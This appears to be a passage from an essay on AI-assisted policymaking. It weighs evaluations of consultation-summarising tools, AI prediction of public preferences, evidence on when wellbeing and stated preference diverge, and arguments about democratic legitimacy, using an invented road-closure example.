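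Counting support for the reasons behind a policy can also give a different answer from counting support for the policy. Suppose three councillors would each close a road only if its noise harms sleep and drivers have a decent alternative route. One accepts both claims, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, which points to closing the road, yet two of the three oppose closing it. *Collective agency and positive political theory* discusses both procedures and argues that voting on reasons is better suited to reaching well-supported decisions. An AI tool that reports how often each reason appears in a consultation should therefore also report how many people support the policy.

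### How AI summarises consultations

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Consult tool first drafts a list of themes from the responses to a question, which officials can edit. A language model then labels each response with the themes it contains, and a dashboard shows how common each theme is.

The government has published several tests of the labels. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test on a live consultation, which was about cosmetic procedures in Scotland. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* covers a review of the water industry, for which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. In the largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125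 people checked 87,738 responses on disability benefits.

The tests use an F1 score. For a single response, this is twice the number of labels two readers share, divided by the total number of labels they gave. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
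| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Consult appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the design of the benefits test almost guarantees that result. Reviewers started from Consult's labels and changed those they disagreed with. Suppose Consult labels a response "sleep", one reviewer adds "safety" and another adds "cost". Consult scores 0.67 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.5 against each other, because each changed Consult's answer in a different way.

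People may also accept a label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool scored 0.93 when reviewers corrected its labels and 0.75 when people labelled the responses without seeing its work. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but Consult would probably still score lower than 0.82 against someone who hadn't seen its labels. Where the department could compare them, the transport tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, which suggests that these tools label about as consistently as human analysts do.

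Tools like Consult are less reliable at noticing what is missing from the list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 14% of responses as containing something the list didn't cover. They used that label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In the later benefits test, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses this way, and the share was almost the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents. But the Incubator for AI left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses when it checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly. If 2% of residents pointed out that the closure would stop night-shift nurses getting to the hospital, a tool could miss that point and still pass this check.

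Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, wants AI summaries to preserve disagreement, let officials trace each claim back to what people wrote, and let the people described challenge the summary. Those standards would help the nurses, but they wouldn't fix a consultation in which the wrong people responded. Even a flawless summary of the vaping responses would have reported what the bots submitted. Consult is still used on only a small number of live consultations, and the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 as the date for a wider rollout.

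### Predicting what people would say

AI can also predict preferences that nobody has expressed. A predicted preference is a model's forecast of what a person or group would say they want. For example, the council could describe its residents to a language model, ask how each would respond to the closure, and get answers within an hour.

Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish several ways a government might use such forecasts, including as a tool for learning about public opinion and as part of the decision procedure. In the first case, the council reads that shift workers will probably object and looks into why. In the second, the model's forecast replaces a vote. Accuracy is far from enough to justify the second use, and *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues against letting predictions of voters' judgments replace fair democratic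 procedures.

A forecast can also be about a group or an individual. A prediction that about 60% of residents will oppose a policy can be right even when the model is wrong about many of them. A forecast for one named resident needs personal data and could be wrong in a way she would care about.

Lim and Savulescu also separate predicting preferences from inferring values. A model might predict that a resident will vote against the closure, or infer from what she has said and done that she cares about her neighbours' sleep and about getting home. The inference is more useful for designing a new option, such as a closure with permits for shift workers, but harder to check. A vote can prove a prediction wrong, whereas a resident's values may never show up in a single answer. (A model that judges what would be good for her is doing something different again.)

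Even perfect knowledge of public preferences wouldn't settle every policy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* gives these preferences an important role where ethical theories reasonably disagree, provided people have formed their preferences with as little bias and prejudice as possible. Where the theories firmly agree, it holds that a contrary preference should not prevail, however many people share it.

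### How accurate the predictions are

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Models given only demographic descriptions were less accurate, and their accuracy varied more between racial and ideological groups.

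A Brazilian test predicted people's choices between policy proposals, using information that is easier for a council to collect than two-hour interviews with every resident. Volunteers compared pairs of proposals from a set of 67, drawn from the 2022 presidential programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models were right 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They predicted the choices of liberal and university-educated participants more accurately than those of the others.

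The models in both tests are now old, and current ones may well do better. But the newer models in Powdthavee's life-satisfaction study still understated how much people differ, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect disagreement.

If a model is more accurate for one side than the other, it can misidentify the majority view even when it is right about most people. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the residents who support the closure but only 65% of those who oppose it. If 60% are opposed, it is right about 71% of residents, which is within the Brazilian range. But it classes only 47% of all residents as opponents (39% correctly and 8% wrongly), so the council would wrongly conclude that most residents support the closure. Predicting the views of more residents wouldn't help, because the errors would still overstate support. The council could correct for them by polling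 a random sample and comparing the answers with the predictions, but that poll would already give it an estimate of support.

### Preferences that depend on being asked

Revel and Pénigaud argue that preferences are partly formed by the process of asking for them, a problem that better accuracy would not remove. A resident may have no settled view of the closure until someone asks, and the view she then forms depends on the options, on what she learns and on whether she has to explain herself to a neighbour who can't sleep. This is also why people's answers can change after they hear evidence and discuss it. A model trained on polls predicts what she would tell a pollster, but it doesn't reveal a deeper preference behind her answer.

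They make a similar point about the public as a whole. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures for finding it. There are only "reasonable representations" of it, which respond to real changes in opinion but can be wrong. The circle of majorities is an example. Ana, Ben and Cara each have clear preferences, but there is no fact about which option they want most as a group until someone chooses a way of counting.

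So Revel and Pénigaud want AI-generated pictures of public opinion to work like compasses, which help people find their way without fixing the route. Such a picture could show residents that opponents of the closure also want less noise, and some might change their minds. If the output is binding, they lose that chance. People need to be able to question and revise a representation of themselves, and Revel and Pénigaud worry that a public that relies too heavily on these tools will come to mistake their output for its own judgment. They cite Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

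Elections are imperfect representations too, and they bind everybody, so the lack of a single collective will can't be the whole case against binding predictions. The better reason is that voters take part in an election. They hear the campaign, make up their minds and know that their own act counted. A resident whose vote a model has predicted has done none of this, even if the prediction is correct.

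Lim and Savulescu's proposal avoids much of this objection. They describe policymakers using predictions to screen policies for likely worries, to check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and to justify proposals. In the first two uses, the council still decides, and a forecast can improve the process that forms people's preferences. If the model predicts that night-shift nurses will object, the council can add a permit scheme to the options before consulting anyone. Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies similarly say in *AI use needs a cautionary pause* that simulated answers should be starting points, not public opinion itself.

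The protection is weaker if the council stops there. A forecast that reassures officials gives them a reason to skip the consultation, and then residents never get to form a view, which might have differed from the forecast. Using predictions to justify a policy is even harder to defend. Revel and Pénigaud list rationalising political outcomes after the event among the dangerous uses of these tools. A council that had already chosen the closure could announce that residents would support it when no resident had said so. The council could reasonably cite a forecast as its reason for consulting the nurses, but it would have to ask them before claiming their support.

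## How often wellbeing and preference disagree, and why

The night closure is an invented case in which wellbeing and preference conflict. Much of the evidence on real conflicts comes from private decisions, because researchers can ask the same person which option she would choose and which would make her more satisfied.

### Choices and expected satisfaction

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Each group received some of the study's 13 scenarios, which each had two options. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

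The option people said would make them happier matched the one they said they would choose 83% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%. It was very high for a choice between an apple and an orange, which the researchers included because little besides enjoyment was at stake. It was much lower when students chose between following their passion and a more practical career. Of the students who expected a difference, 62% said following their passion would make them happier, but only 30% said they would do it.

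Another scenario offered two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other paid $140,000, but its unusual schedule allowed only about six hours.

| Group | Expected to be happier with more sleep | Would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 81% | 75% |
| Denver patients | 70% | 59% |
| Cornell students | 52% | 30% |

In every group, nearly all the people whose answers didn't match expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the better-paid job. Only a quarter of the students gave mismatched answers, but that was enough to reverse the majority. A narrow majority expected to be happier in the job with more sleep, yet more than two-thirds would choose the better-paid one, so an adviser's recommendation would depend on which answer it followed. The 83% agreement between individual answers therefore doesn't mean that following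 expected happiness and following choices would lead to the same policy 83% of the time. They could nearly always lead to the same policy if the mismatches cancel out, but a few mismatches can change a close decision if most run the same way.

People's choices leaned towards money in all seven scenarios that offered more of it. If money counts for more in people's choices than in their satisfaction, any WELLBY price based on studies of income will be higher than what they would pay. That may be another reason why Anglian Water's wellbeing figures for flooding were the higher ones.

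These choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points, still most of the 10.8 found when the same people answered both. Only 7% of the students said afterwards that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes. Among the Denver patients, a question about life satisfaction produced mismatches 11% of the time, compared with 17% for two questions about happiness. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses WELLBYs, which are based on life satisfaction.

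Real decisions show a similar pattern. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a later study by some of the same researchers, who surveyed students from 23 medical schools about the hospital training posts they had just ranked. The rankings matched the students' expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students had prioritized prestige or the place their spouse preferred.

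In all these studies, though, both answers are predictions. A student who misjudges how much a lack of sleep would bother her makes the same mistake in both answers, so the mistake can't explain why they differ. Measured wellbeing draws on how people's lives have turned out, so it can also conflict with what they say they want because they predicted wrongly. Wellbeing and stated preference could therefore disagree more often on real policies than these surveys suggest.

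### What people want besides their own satisfaction

To find out what else influenced the students' choices, Benjamin and colleagues had them compare the options on 11 more aspects of life. A student's own happiness was by far the best single predictor of her choice. It explained 38% of the variation in choices, the other 11 aspects together explained 21%, and all 12 explained 41%. Of the other aspects, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most.

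The small increase from 38% to 41% is an average that includes trivial choices, such as the one between an apple and an orange. For the choice between passion and career, the other aspects raised the explained share from 24% to 37%. In a pilot question, the researchers also asked about living in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. People who chose the freedoms despite expecting to be happier without them significantly outnumbered those who did the opposite. A government that followed expected happiness alone would treat their choice as a mistake.

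Three of the researchers returned to the subject with a much larger survey in *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to rate aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then to choose between small improvements or losses in those aspects. A respondent might choose between two more points of family happiness and six more points of excitement, with everything else staying the same. If she prefers the family happiness, a point of it is worth more than three times as much to her as a point of excitement. A statistical model used many such choices to estimate the value of a point for each of 126 aspects.

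The researchers collected over a million choices from 3,358 people and based their main estimates on 574,282 choices by 896 of them. The health of one's children ranked first, with a point worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. In slides presenting the results, Benjamin and colleagues list a partner's health second and the health of parents and siblings third. Most of the highest-ranked aspects concerned family, financial security or health. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and a group of sleep-related aspects was close to average.

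The respondents were American online workers, not a representative sample, and some may have wanted to look like good parents. The researchers tested for this by asking which aspects people would claim to want less than they do, and the answers explained 15% of the variation in the estimates. A harder problem is that a parent may be unable to imagine her child falling ill while her own life satisfaction stays the same, as the question requires. If so, some of the value she seems to place on her child's health is value she places on her own satisfaction.

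Satisfaction does better when people choose between whole lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey of 13,000 people in the UK and the US. Between 57% and 82% of British answers favoured a life high in wellbeing over one high in income, family, career or education. Health was the only alternative that most favoured over wellbeing. Both these and the 2025 results can be right, because someone might refuse a miserable life with a close family and still, starting from the life she has, prefer one more point of family happiness to one more point of satisfaction. Most policies change lives a little, so the 2025 results are probably the better guide to them.

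### Four causes of disagreement

When a policy does better on measured wellbeing but the public opposes it, there are at least four possible explanations. The table shows how each might apply to a resident who opposes the night closure.

| Cause | Why she opposes it | What would suggest this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misprediction | She expects the detour to bother her more than it would | She changes her mind after living with the closure |
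| Other aims | She would sleep better but wants to be free to drive at night | She accepts the wellbeing estimate and still objects |
| Concern for others | She thinks the closure is unfair to night-shift nurses | She drops her objection once nurses get permits |
| Omission | She would feel unsafe on an empty street, which the life-satisfaction score barely registers | A survey question about safety picks up the effect |

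Adler and colleagues tested whether misprediction explains why some people choose health over happiness. They asked 4,008 people to choose between a happy life in poor physical health and an unhappy life in excellent health. A random half first read a passage explaining that many people with a long-term illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. The passage made people more likely to choose the happy life, but their own health had a much larger effect, with people in poorer health choosing the happy life more often. So misprediction explains some of the preference for health, but either it isn't the main cause or a short passage can't fully correct it.

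They also found that people chose the happy life more often for a friend than for themselves. Voters who think about their neighbours may therefore care more about satisfaction than their private choices suggest. Concern for others could also make voters care less about satisfaction, as it does for the resident who worries about the nurses. The 2025 survey doesn't show how much people care about strangers. Feeling generous ranked 107th of 126 aspects, but someone can want nurses to get home without caring whether she feels generous.

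Omission and other aims are hard to tell apart because both leave a preference that the satisfaction score doesn't explain. People also interpret the survey question differently. According to UCLA Anderson Review, unemployed people tend to answer about how they feel now, while employed people draw more on their lives as a whole. This difference may account for part of the gap between the groups' scores, in which case the gap would mislead a government deciding how much to spend on jobs.

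### When somebody else takes the choice away

Economists often use people's own choices to estimate what a policy is worth to them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) argues that this fails when people care about the experience of choosing. In the paper's example, Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She would love somebody else to give her all of it, but asking for that would also make her responsible, so none of her choices reveals what she wants to happen.

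The same problem arises when a government removes an option. Let X be the set of options a person has, x the one she picks and U(X, x) how well off she is as a result. Suppose that having the options in X also matters to her in itself, by an amount W(X). Her total is then

U(X, x) + W(X).

X stays the same while she is choosing, so W(X) is the same whichever option she picks and doesn't influence her choice. But a policy that removes an option changes X, which can change W(X).

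Say a driver values the main road at 7, the detour at 5 and having both open at w. When both are open, she takes the main road whatever w is, because 7 + w is more than 5 + w. If the council closes the main road, she goes from 7 + w to 5, a loss of 2 + w. Her past journeys may help the council estimate the 2, but it can't learn w from them. It can't learn w from a vote on the closure either, because a resident who votes to close the road has still exercised a choice, unlike one who has the closure imposed on her.

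The value of w can be positive or negative. In an online experiment on dividing money by Bernheim and colleagues, participants were better off with a given split if a computer had picked it, without revealing the alternative, than if they had picked it themselves. The difference was larger for unequal splits, which fits Norma's guilt. In surveys on other decisions, however, people expected to benefit more from regular reminders about important decisions, or from higher penalties for taking retirement savings early, if taking part was voluntary.

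To solve this, they combine the two kinds of evidence. They ask people what they expect to feel under each option, use people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters, and apply those weights to cases where somebody else decides. Happiness and satisfaction scores weren't enough alone, because other feelings also helped to predict what people chose. A life-satisfaction survey taken after the night closure might reflect some resentment at losing the road, but the score would mix it with any benefit from better sleep.

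### Cigarette taxes

A smoker who buys a packet every day appears to want cigarettes. On one economic theory, smokers have already weighed the pleasure against the harm, so a cigarette tax can only make them worse off. On another, they lack self-control, and the tax helps them smoke less, which they already want to do.

The second theory assumes that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose a cigarette brings 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of harm later, and a smoker counts future effects at half their value. Today she weighs 5 units of pleasure against 4 of harm, so she smokes. When she thinks about next week's cigarette, both effects are in the future, so she weighs 2.5 against 4 and plans not to smoke. Next week she weighs 5 against 4 again and smokes. A tax that takes 2 units off the pleasure would leave 3 against 4, so she would stick to her plan.

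Both theories predict that a tax reduces smoking, so sales can't show which is right. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) instead compared happiness surveys from the United States (1973 to 1998) and Canada (1985 to 1998) with changes in local cigarette taxes. Because a tax can turn smokers into non-smokers, they used age, income, education and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to smoke. They tested whether happiness changed differently for likely smokers than for other people when taxes rose.

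Cigarette taxes reduced unhappiness among likely smokers in both countries. In the United States, each extra cent of tax cut the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by about 0.16 percentage points, relative to likely non-smokers. Other taxes did not show this pattern. On these figures, a tax of 50 cents a packet would raise a smoker's happiness as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top quarter. That is hard to believe, because the tax would cost a packet-a-day smoker only about $180 a year. The later journal version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), concludes more cautiously that the effects are far more complex than simple rational models might predict.

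*Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) found the opposite in European data from 629,930 people in 40 countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. A 50% price rise was associated with a fall of about 0.09 points, on a four-point scale, in the life satisfaction of likely smokers. Satisfaction also fell as prices rose among smokers who had tried to quit and failed, the people a tax should help most. Smoking bans raised that group's satisfaction, perhaps by reducing temptation. Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that the North American study may have gone wrong by leaving out smoking bans and other tobacco policies introduced alongside higher taxes.

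*Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2016) reports that tax rises in Britain between 1991 and 2008 modestly improved the wellbeing of likely smokers relative to other people, and that a smoking ban had no similar effect. But a relative gain can mean that non-smokers became less happy, and Odermatt and Stutzer note that the net effect on British smokers is unclear.

The New Republic's *Taxes* describes cigarette taxes as a rare example of a popular tax in America. Most voters don't smoke, though, so their popularity shows little about what smokers want. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a finding that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit. Of the high-school seniors who smoked and said they would quit within five years, only 31% had done so. Smokers who want to quit don't necessarily want to pay more for cigarettes, but these findings suggest that their daily purchases are a poor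 guide to what they want.

Weak self-control is therefore the best explanation for why smokers buy cigarettes that lower their wellbeing. It resembles misprediction, since many smokers wrongly expect to quit, but a smoker can know that smoking is bad for her and still smoke. The evidence that many smokers struggle with self-control is fairly strong. It remains uncertain whether cigarette taxes make them more satisfied, because studies disagree on whether the effect is positive or negative.

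### Stockholm's congestion charge

In a trial from January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city, and in September residents voted on whether to bring the charge back. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson describes the results in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014). Traffic in and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth. Support in the city rose from a little over a third before the trial to 53% in the referendum, and to around 70% by 2011. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes in 2006, and most voters there opposed the charge, so the result depended partly on whose votes counted.

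The wellbeing evidence is less direct. *Congestion Pricing, Air Pollution and Children's Health* (Simeonova, Currie and colleagues, 2018) found that the congestion charge reduced air pollution by 5% to 15% and that young children had fewer acute asthma attacks. Fewer asthma attacks surely make families better off, but neither they nor shorter queues are measures of life satisfaction. An adviser would have to estimate how much satisfaction both add, then subtract what drivers lose by paying the charge or giving up trips.

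Residents expected a nuisance and got emptier streets, so misprediction could explain the early opposition. But support may also have grown because people tend to accept whatever is already in place. Attitudes also warmed in Gothenburg after it introduced a similar charge in 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) concluded that acceptance of the status quo explained most of that change, and that new beliefs about the charge's effects explained little. If Stockholm was similar, the later support doesn't prove that the early opponents had misjudged their own interests. Opinion clearly changed after the trial, but it is much less certain that misprediction was the main reason.

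### The first UK lockdown

In the spring of 2020 the British government had to decide when to end its first lockdown. Richard Layard, Andrew Clark and colleagues used WELLBYs to compare possible dates in *When to Release the Lockdown?* (2020). Ending it sooner would help incomes, jobs, mental health and schooling but lead to more deaths from Covid-19. On their illustrative figures, the benefits of ending the lockdown began to exceed the harms around 1 June.

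As a simplified example of such a comparison, suppose a month of lockdown lowers the life satisfaction of 60 million people by half a point. The loss is 60 million × 0.5 × 1/12 = 2.5 million WELLBYs. If each person who dies loses ten years of life, and each year would have had a satisfaction of 7.5, each death is a loss of 75 WELLBYs. By this measure, the lockdown is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 33,000 deaths. That threshold depends heavily on scoring death as 0 and on assuming that many small losses can add up to outweigh a life.

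YouGov found 93% public support for the lockdown just after the prime minister announced it in March. In early May, only 17% of respondents to an Opinium poll thought the conditions for considering reopening schools had been met. These results may conflict with the wellbeing analysis less than they seem to. Someone could oppose reopening in early May and accept it in June, when the analysis recommended it. The pollsters also didn't ask people to weigh deaths against lost schooling and jobs.

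To the extent that measured wellbeing and public preference conflicted over the lockdown, concern for others is the most plausible cause. Many people at low risk accepted restrictions that mainly protected the old and the ill, and may have seen this as a duty that outweighed any amount of boredom. Misprediction could also have contributed, since people were frightened and may have overestimated their own risk. A survey of wellbeing during the lockdown couldn't easily separate the effects of the virus from those of the restrictions, because they arrived almost together and both made people anxious. No single explanation deserves much confidence, because the WELLBY figures were illustrative and the polls and the analysis addressed different questions.

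## Legitimacy and the argument for following what citizens say

Suppose the council tries the night closure for six months. Residents sleep better and report more satisfaction with their lives, yet 60% of them still oppose making the closure permanent. How much weight their opposition should now get depends on whether the council asked them because it wanted a clue to what would be good for them or because it thought the choice was theirs to make.

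### Preference as evidence and preference as authority

Economists usually judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, though people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend this practice on the grounds that what people want is reliable evidence of what is good for them, if they are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, spells out three assumptions behind this defence: people have true beliefs about their options, they are competent judges of what would benefit them, and they choose with their own wellbeing in mind. A resident who overestimates how much the detour will bother her violates the second assumption, and one who objects for the sake of the night-shift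 nurses violates the third.

If a preference counts only as evidence of welfare, other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the council starts out thinking the closure is equally likely to leave residents better or worse off. It judges that majority opposition is twice as likely if the closure would harm them, so the poll lowers the chance that it helps from 50% to 33%. The council judges the trial's good results ten times as likely if the closure helps, so they raise the chance to 83%. A longer trial could make the poll matter even less. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are poor evidence of welfare.

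But a preference can also have authority, whether or not satisfying it is good for the person who holds it. If a patient refuses an operation that would help her, the surgeon doesn't weigh her refusal against the scans. Hersch mentions a similar reason for a government to follow preferences: the people elected it, so it ought to enact their will. *Public Conception of Political Authority* describes a legitimate authority as one that acts "in our name" rather than "for us". A trial of the closure can measure its effects on sleep, but it can't settle who is entitled to decide. Better estimates of wellbeing therefore weaken the claim that preferences are the best evidence of wellbeing, but not the claim that they have authority. The results might change some residents' minds, but the decision would still be theirs.

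Even as evidence of wellbeing, preferences don't automatically take priority over life-satisfaction surveys. Hersch points out that the same kind of reasoning justifies relying on either choices or surveys, so it can't settle which to follow when they disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that defenders of preferences still have to show that preferences are reliable enough.

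Some philosophers think that preferences are more than evidence of wellbeing. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* supports the theory that being well off consists in having one's informed preferences satisfied. On this theory, if a resident has read the trial results and still wants, for her own sake, to be able to drive home at night, closing the road makes her worse off in that respect, whatever she tells a survey. Anyone who holds this theory has a reason to follow well-informed preferences without appealing to citizens' authority to decide.

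### The argument from an equal say

The argument for authority runs roughly like this:

1. People reasonably disagree about what makes a life good and what is fair.
2. Each of them has an equal claim to a say in decisions that bind them all.
3. Knowing better than others what to do doesn't by itself give anyone a right to decide for them.
4. So a government should settle such disagreements through a procedure that gives everyone an equal say, even if an expert would sometimes choose better.

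The argument's opening premise is hard to deny. An adviser that ranks options by life satisfaction has taken a side in the disagreement about what matters, and a resident who cares more about her freedom than her satisfaction isn't making a mistake that more data would correct.

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) defends giving everyone an equal say, starting from the principle that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. Because people disagree about which policies do that, a government can't prove its equal concern to everybody by pointing to its policies. But it can give them an equal say, which they can all see. In the earlier example, the adviser counted a point lost by a driver the same as a point gained by a neighbour. The driver can't easily confirm this, and he may doubt that points capture what he has lost, but he can confirm that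 he and the neighbour each had one vote.

The philosopher David Estlund also defends democracy but finds a gap in this argument. Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, takes the example of extra votes for the educated, which John Stuart Mill recommended. Giving graduates two votes need not imply that their interests matter more. It could mean only that their judgment is sounder. An AI adviser fits through this gap more easily than a graduate does, since nobody can suspect the software of wanting a quiet street for itself. (The people who commission it are another matter.)

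"I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Estlund calls this kind of reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy." If being right were enough, he writes in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule by finding out whether they were correct. The same objection applies to economists. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are wrong about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

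This test gives an AI adviser good standing to make claims about facts, but very little to decide what the council should aim for. Most reasonable people could accept that lorries wake residents up and that the adviser has estimated how often. Far fewer would accept that the council should maximise life satisfaction, or that a point gained by one person cancels a point lost by another.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan similarly argues that Estlund's objection to expert rule would also rule out democracy. Someone could reasonably object to being governed by neighbours who haven't read the evidence.

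Estlund's best answer, which Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, is that expert rule leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected" to others, while under majority rule a resident who loses the vote on this road may win the next one. Landa and Pevnick object that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, it doesn't carry over to representative democracy. They have a point, because councillors hold power that other residents lack. But residents choose the councillors and can remove them, and they can't do either with a panel of experts.

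Equality can't be the whole argument, though. Estlund observes that tossing a coin also gives everyone equal influence, because nobody has any. People want a procedure that responds to their views and usually produces good decisions, and Estlund's own defence of democracy relies partly on its tendency to produce good ones. So someone who accepts the argument from an equal say still has reason to care what the trial found.

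The argument also supports a vote much better than a poll, because a poll of 1,000 residents gives the others no say, and nobody told the 1,000 that they were deciding anything. Christiano thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, and that many modern states meet this condition because so much in everyone's life depends on the same laws and services. A single road doesn't meet it, since traffic keeps one resident awake every night while another drives through twice a year. So residents may be owed an equal say in electing the council, which decides hundreds of matters, rather than in deciding about each road. If so, an elected council that closes the road against the wishes of 60% may be unwise, but it hasn't exceeded its authority.

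### Input, procedure and results

Political scientists have terms for these competing claims. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* ("Concepts of legitimation beyond the nation state"), describes two ways a government can justify acting against the preferences or interests of those it affects. It can appeal to the people's collective preferences, which he calls input legitimacy, or to their common interests, which he calls output legitimacy. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" for the decision-making process between the two, including how open, accountable and inclusive it is.

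| Part of legitimacy | What it depends on | In the night closure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What people want | The election of the council and, less directly, the poll |
| Throughput | How the government reaches its decision | Whether residents can see and challenge the adviser's options and weights |
| Output | Whether the results serve people | Better sleep and higher life satisfaction |

Expressed preference belongs under input and measured wellbeing under output. Scharpf also links input to the idea of governments as the people's agents and output to the idea of governments as their trustees, which is close to the choice between a delegate and a trustee. He argues that in a nation state the two kinds of justification complete and strengthen each other. That is usually true, since voters tend to want policies that work. But it doesn't help with the night closure, where the council has a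 strong justification of one kind and a weak one of the other.

Relying on results alone is risky because they can turn bad. Average trust in the European Union fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, according to *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), which interprets the fall using the distinction between input and output. Trust isn't the same as legitimacy, since people can distrust a government that has every right to govern. Still, a council that justified the road closure only by the adviser's forecast of a 0.05-point gain would have little to tell the 60% if the gain never appeared.

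Input is also hard to follow when people want different things. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two ways to proceed, which are to seek the widest possible agreement or to let the majority decide. For the road, seeking agreement might lead to a ban on lorries alone, while a majority vote on the closure would leave the road as it is. An adviser that treats the 60% as decisive has chosen majority rule without saying so.

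Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that a good process can't make up for flawed input or output, but that a bad process can undermine both. Even if the council published all of the adviser's code, it could still have ignored its residents. And if residents learned that somebody had quietly given drivers' losses half weight, they might reject a closure they had come to like.

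### When the expert is an algorithm

The arguments so far would apply equally to a committee of human economists. According to a comparison summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expert rule and algorithmic rule both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand and challenge.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. He reasons that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either, and so threatens legitimacy. His definition of "algocracy" includes systems in which software only collects and organises the information and a human decides, so it covers an AI policy adviser. The threat develops gradually, as officials adopt a simple system because it works, extend it because it still works, and end up with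 one that nobody can understand.

Danaher thinks that if a tax authority uses software to choose whom to audit, citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses, not just know that it finds likely evaders. Obstacles to this include commercial and official secrecy, models that learn their own rules from data, and programs built on top of other programs. He doesn't think human review solves the problem. If nobody can interpret the model, the reviewer can't either. If only specialists can interpret it, the public has to take their word for it, and the council again faces the problem Estlund raises about experts.

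Yet Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and an algorithm that catches tax evaders raises money for public services. Carefully designed algorithms might also make some decisions with less bias than human officials do. A government has to weigh the loss of understanding against these gains.

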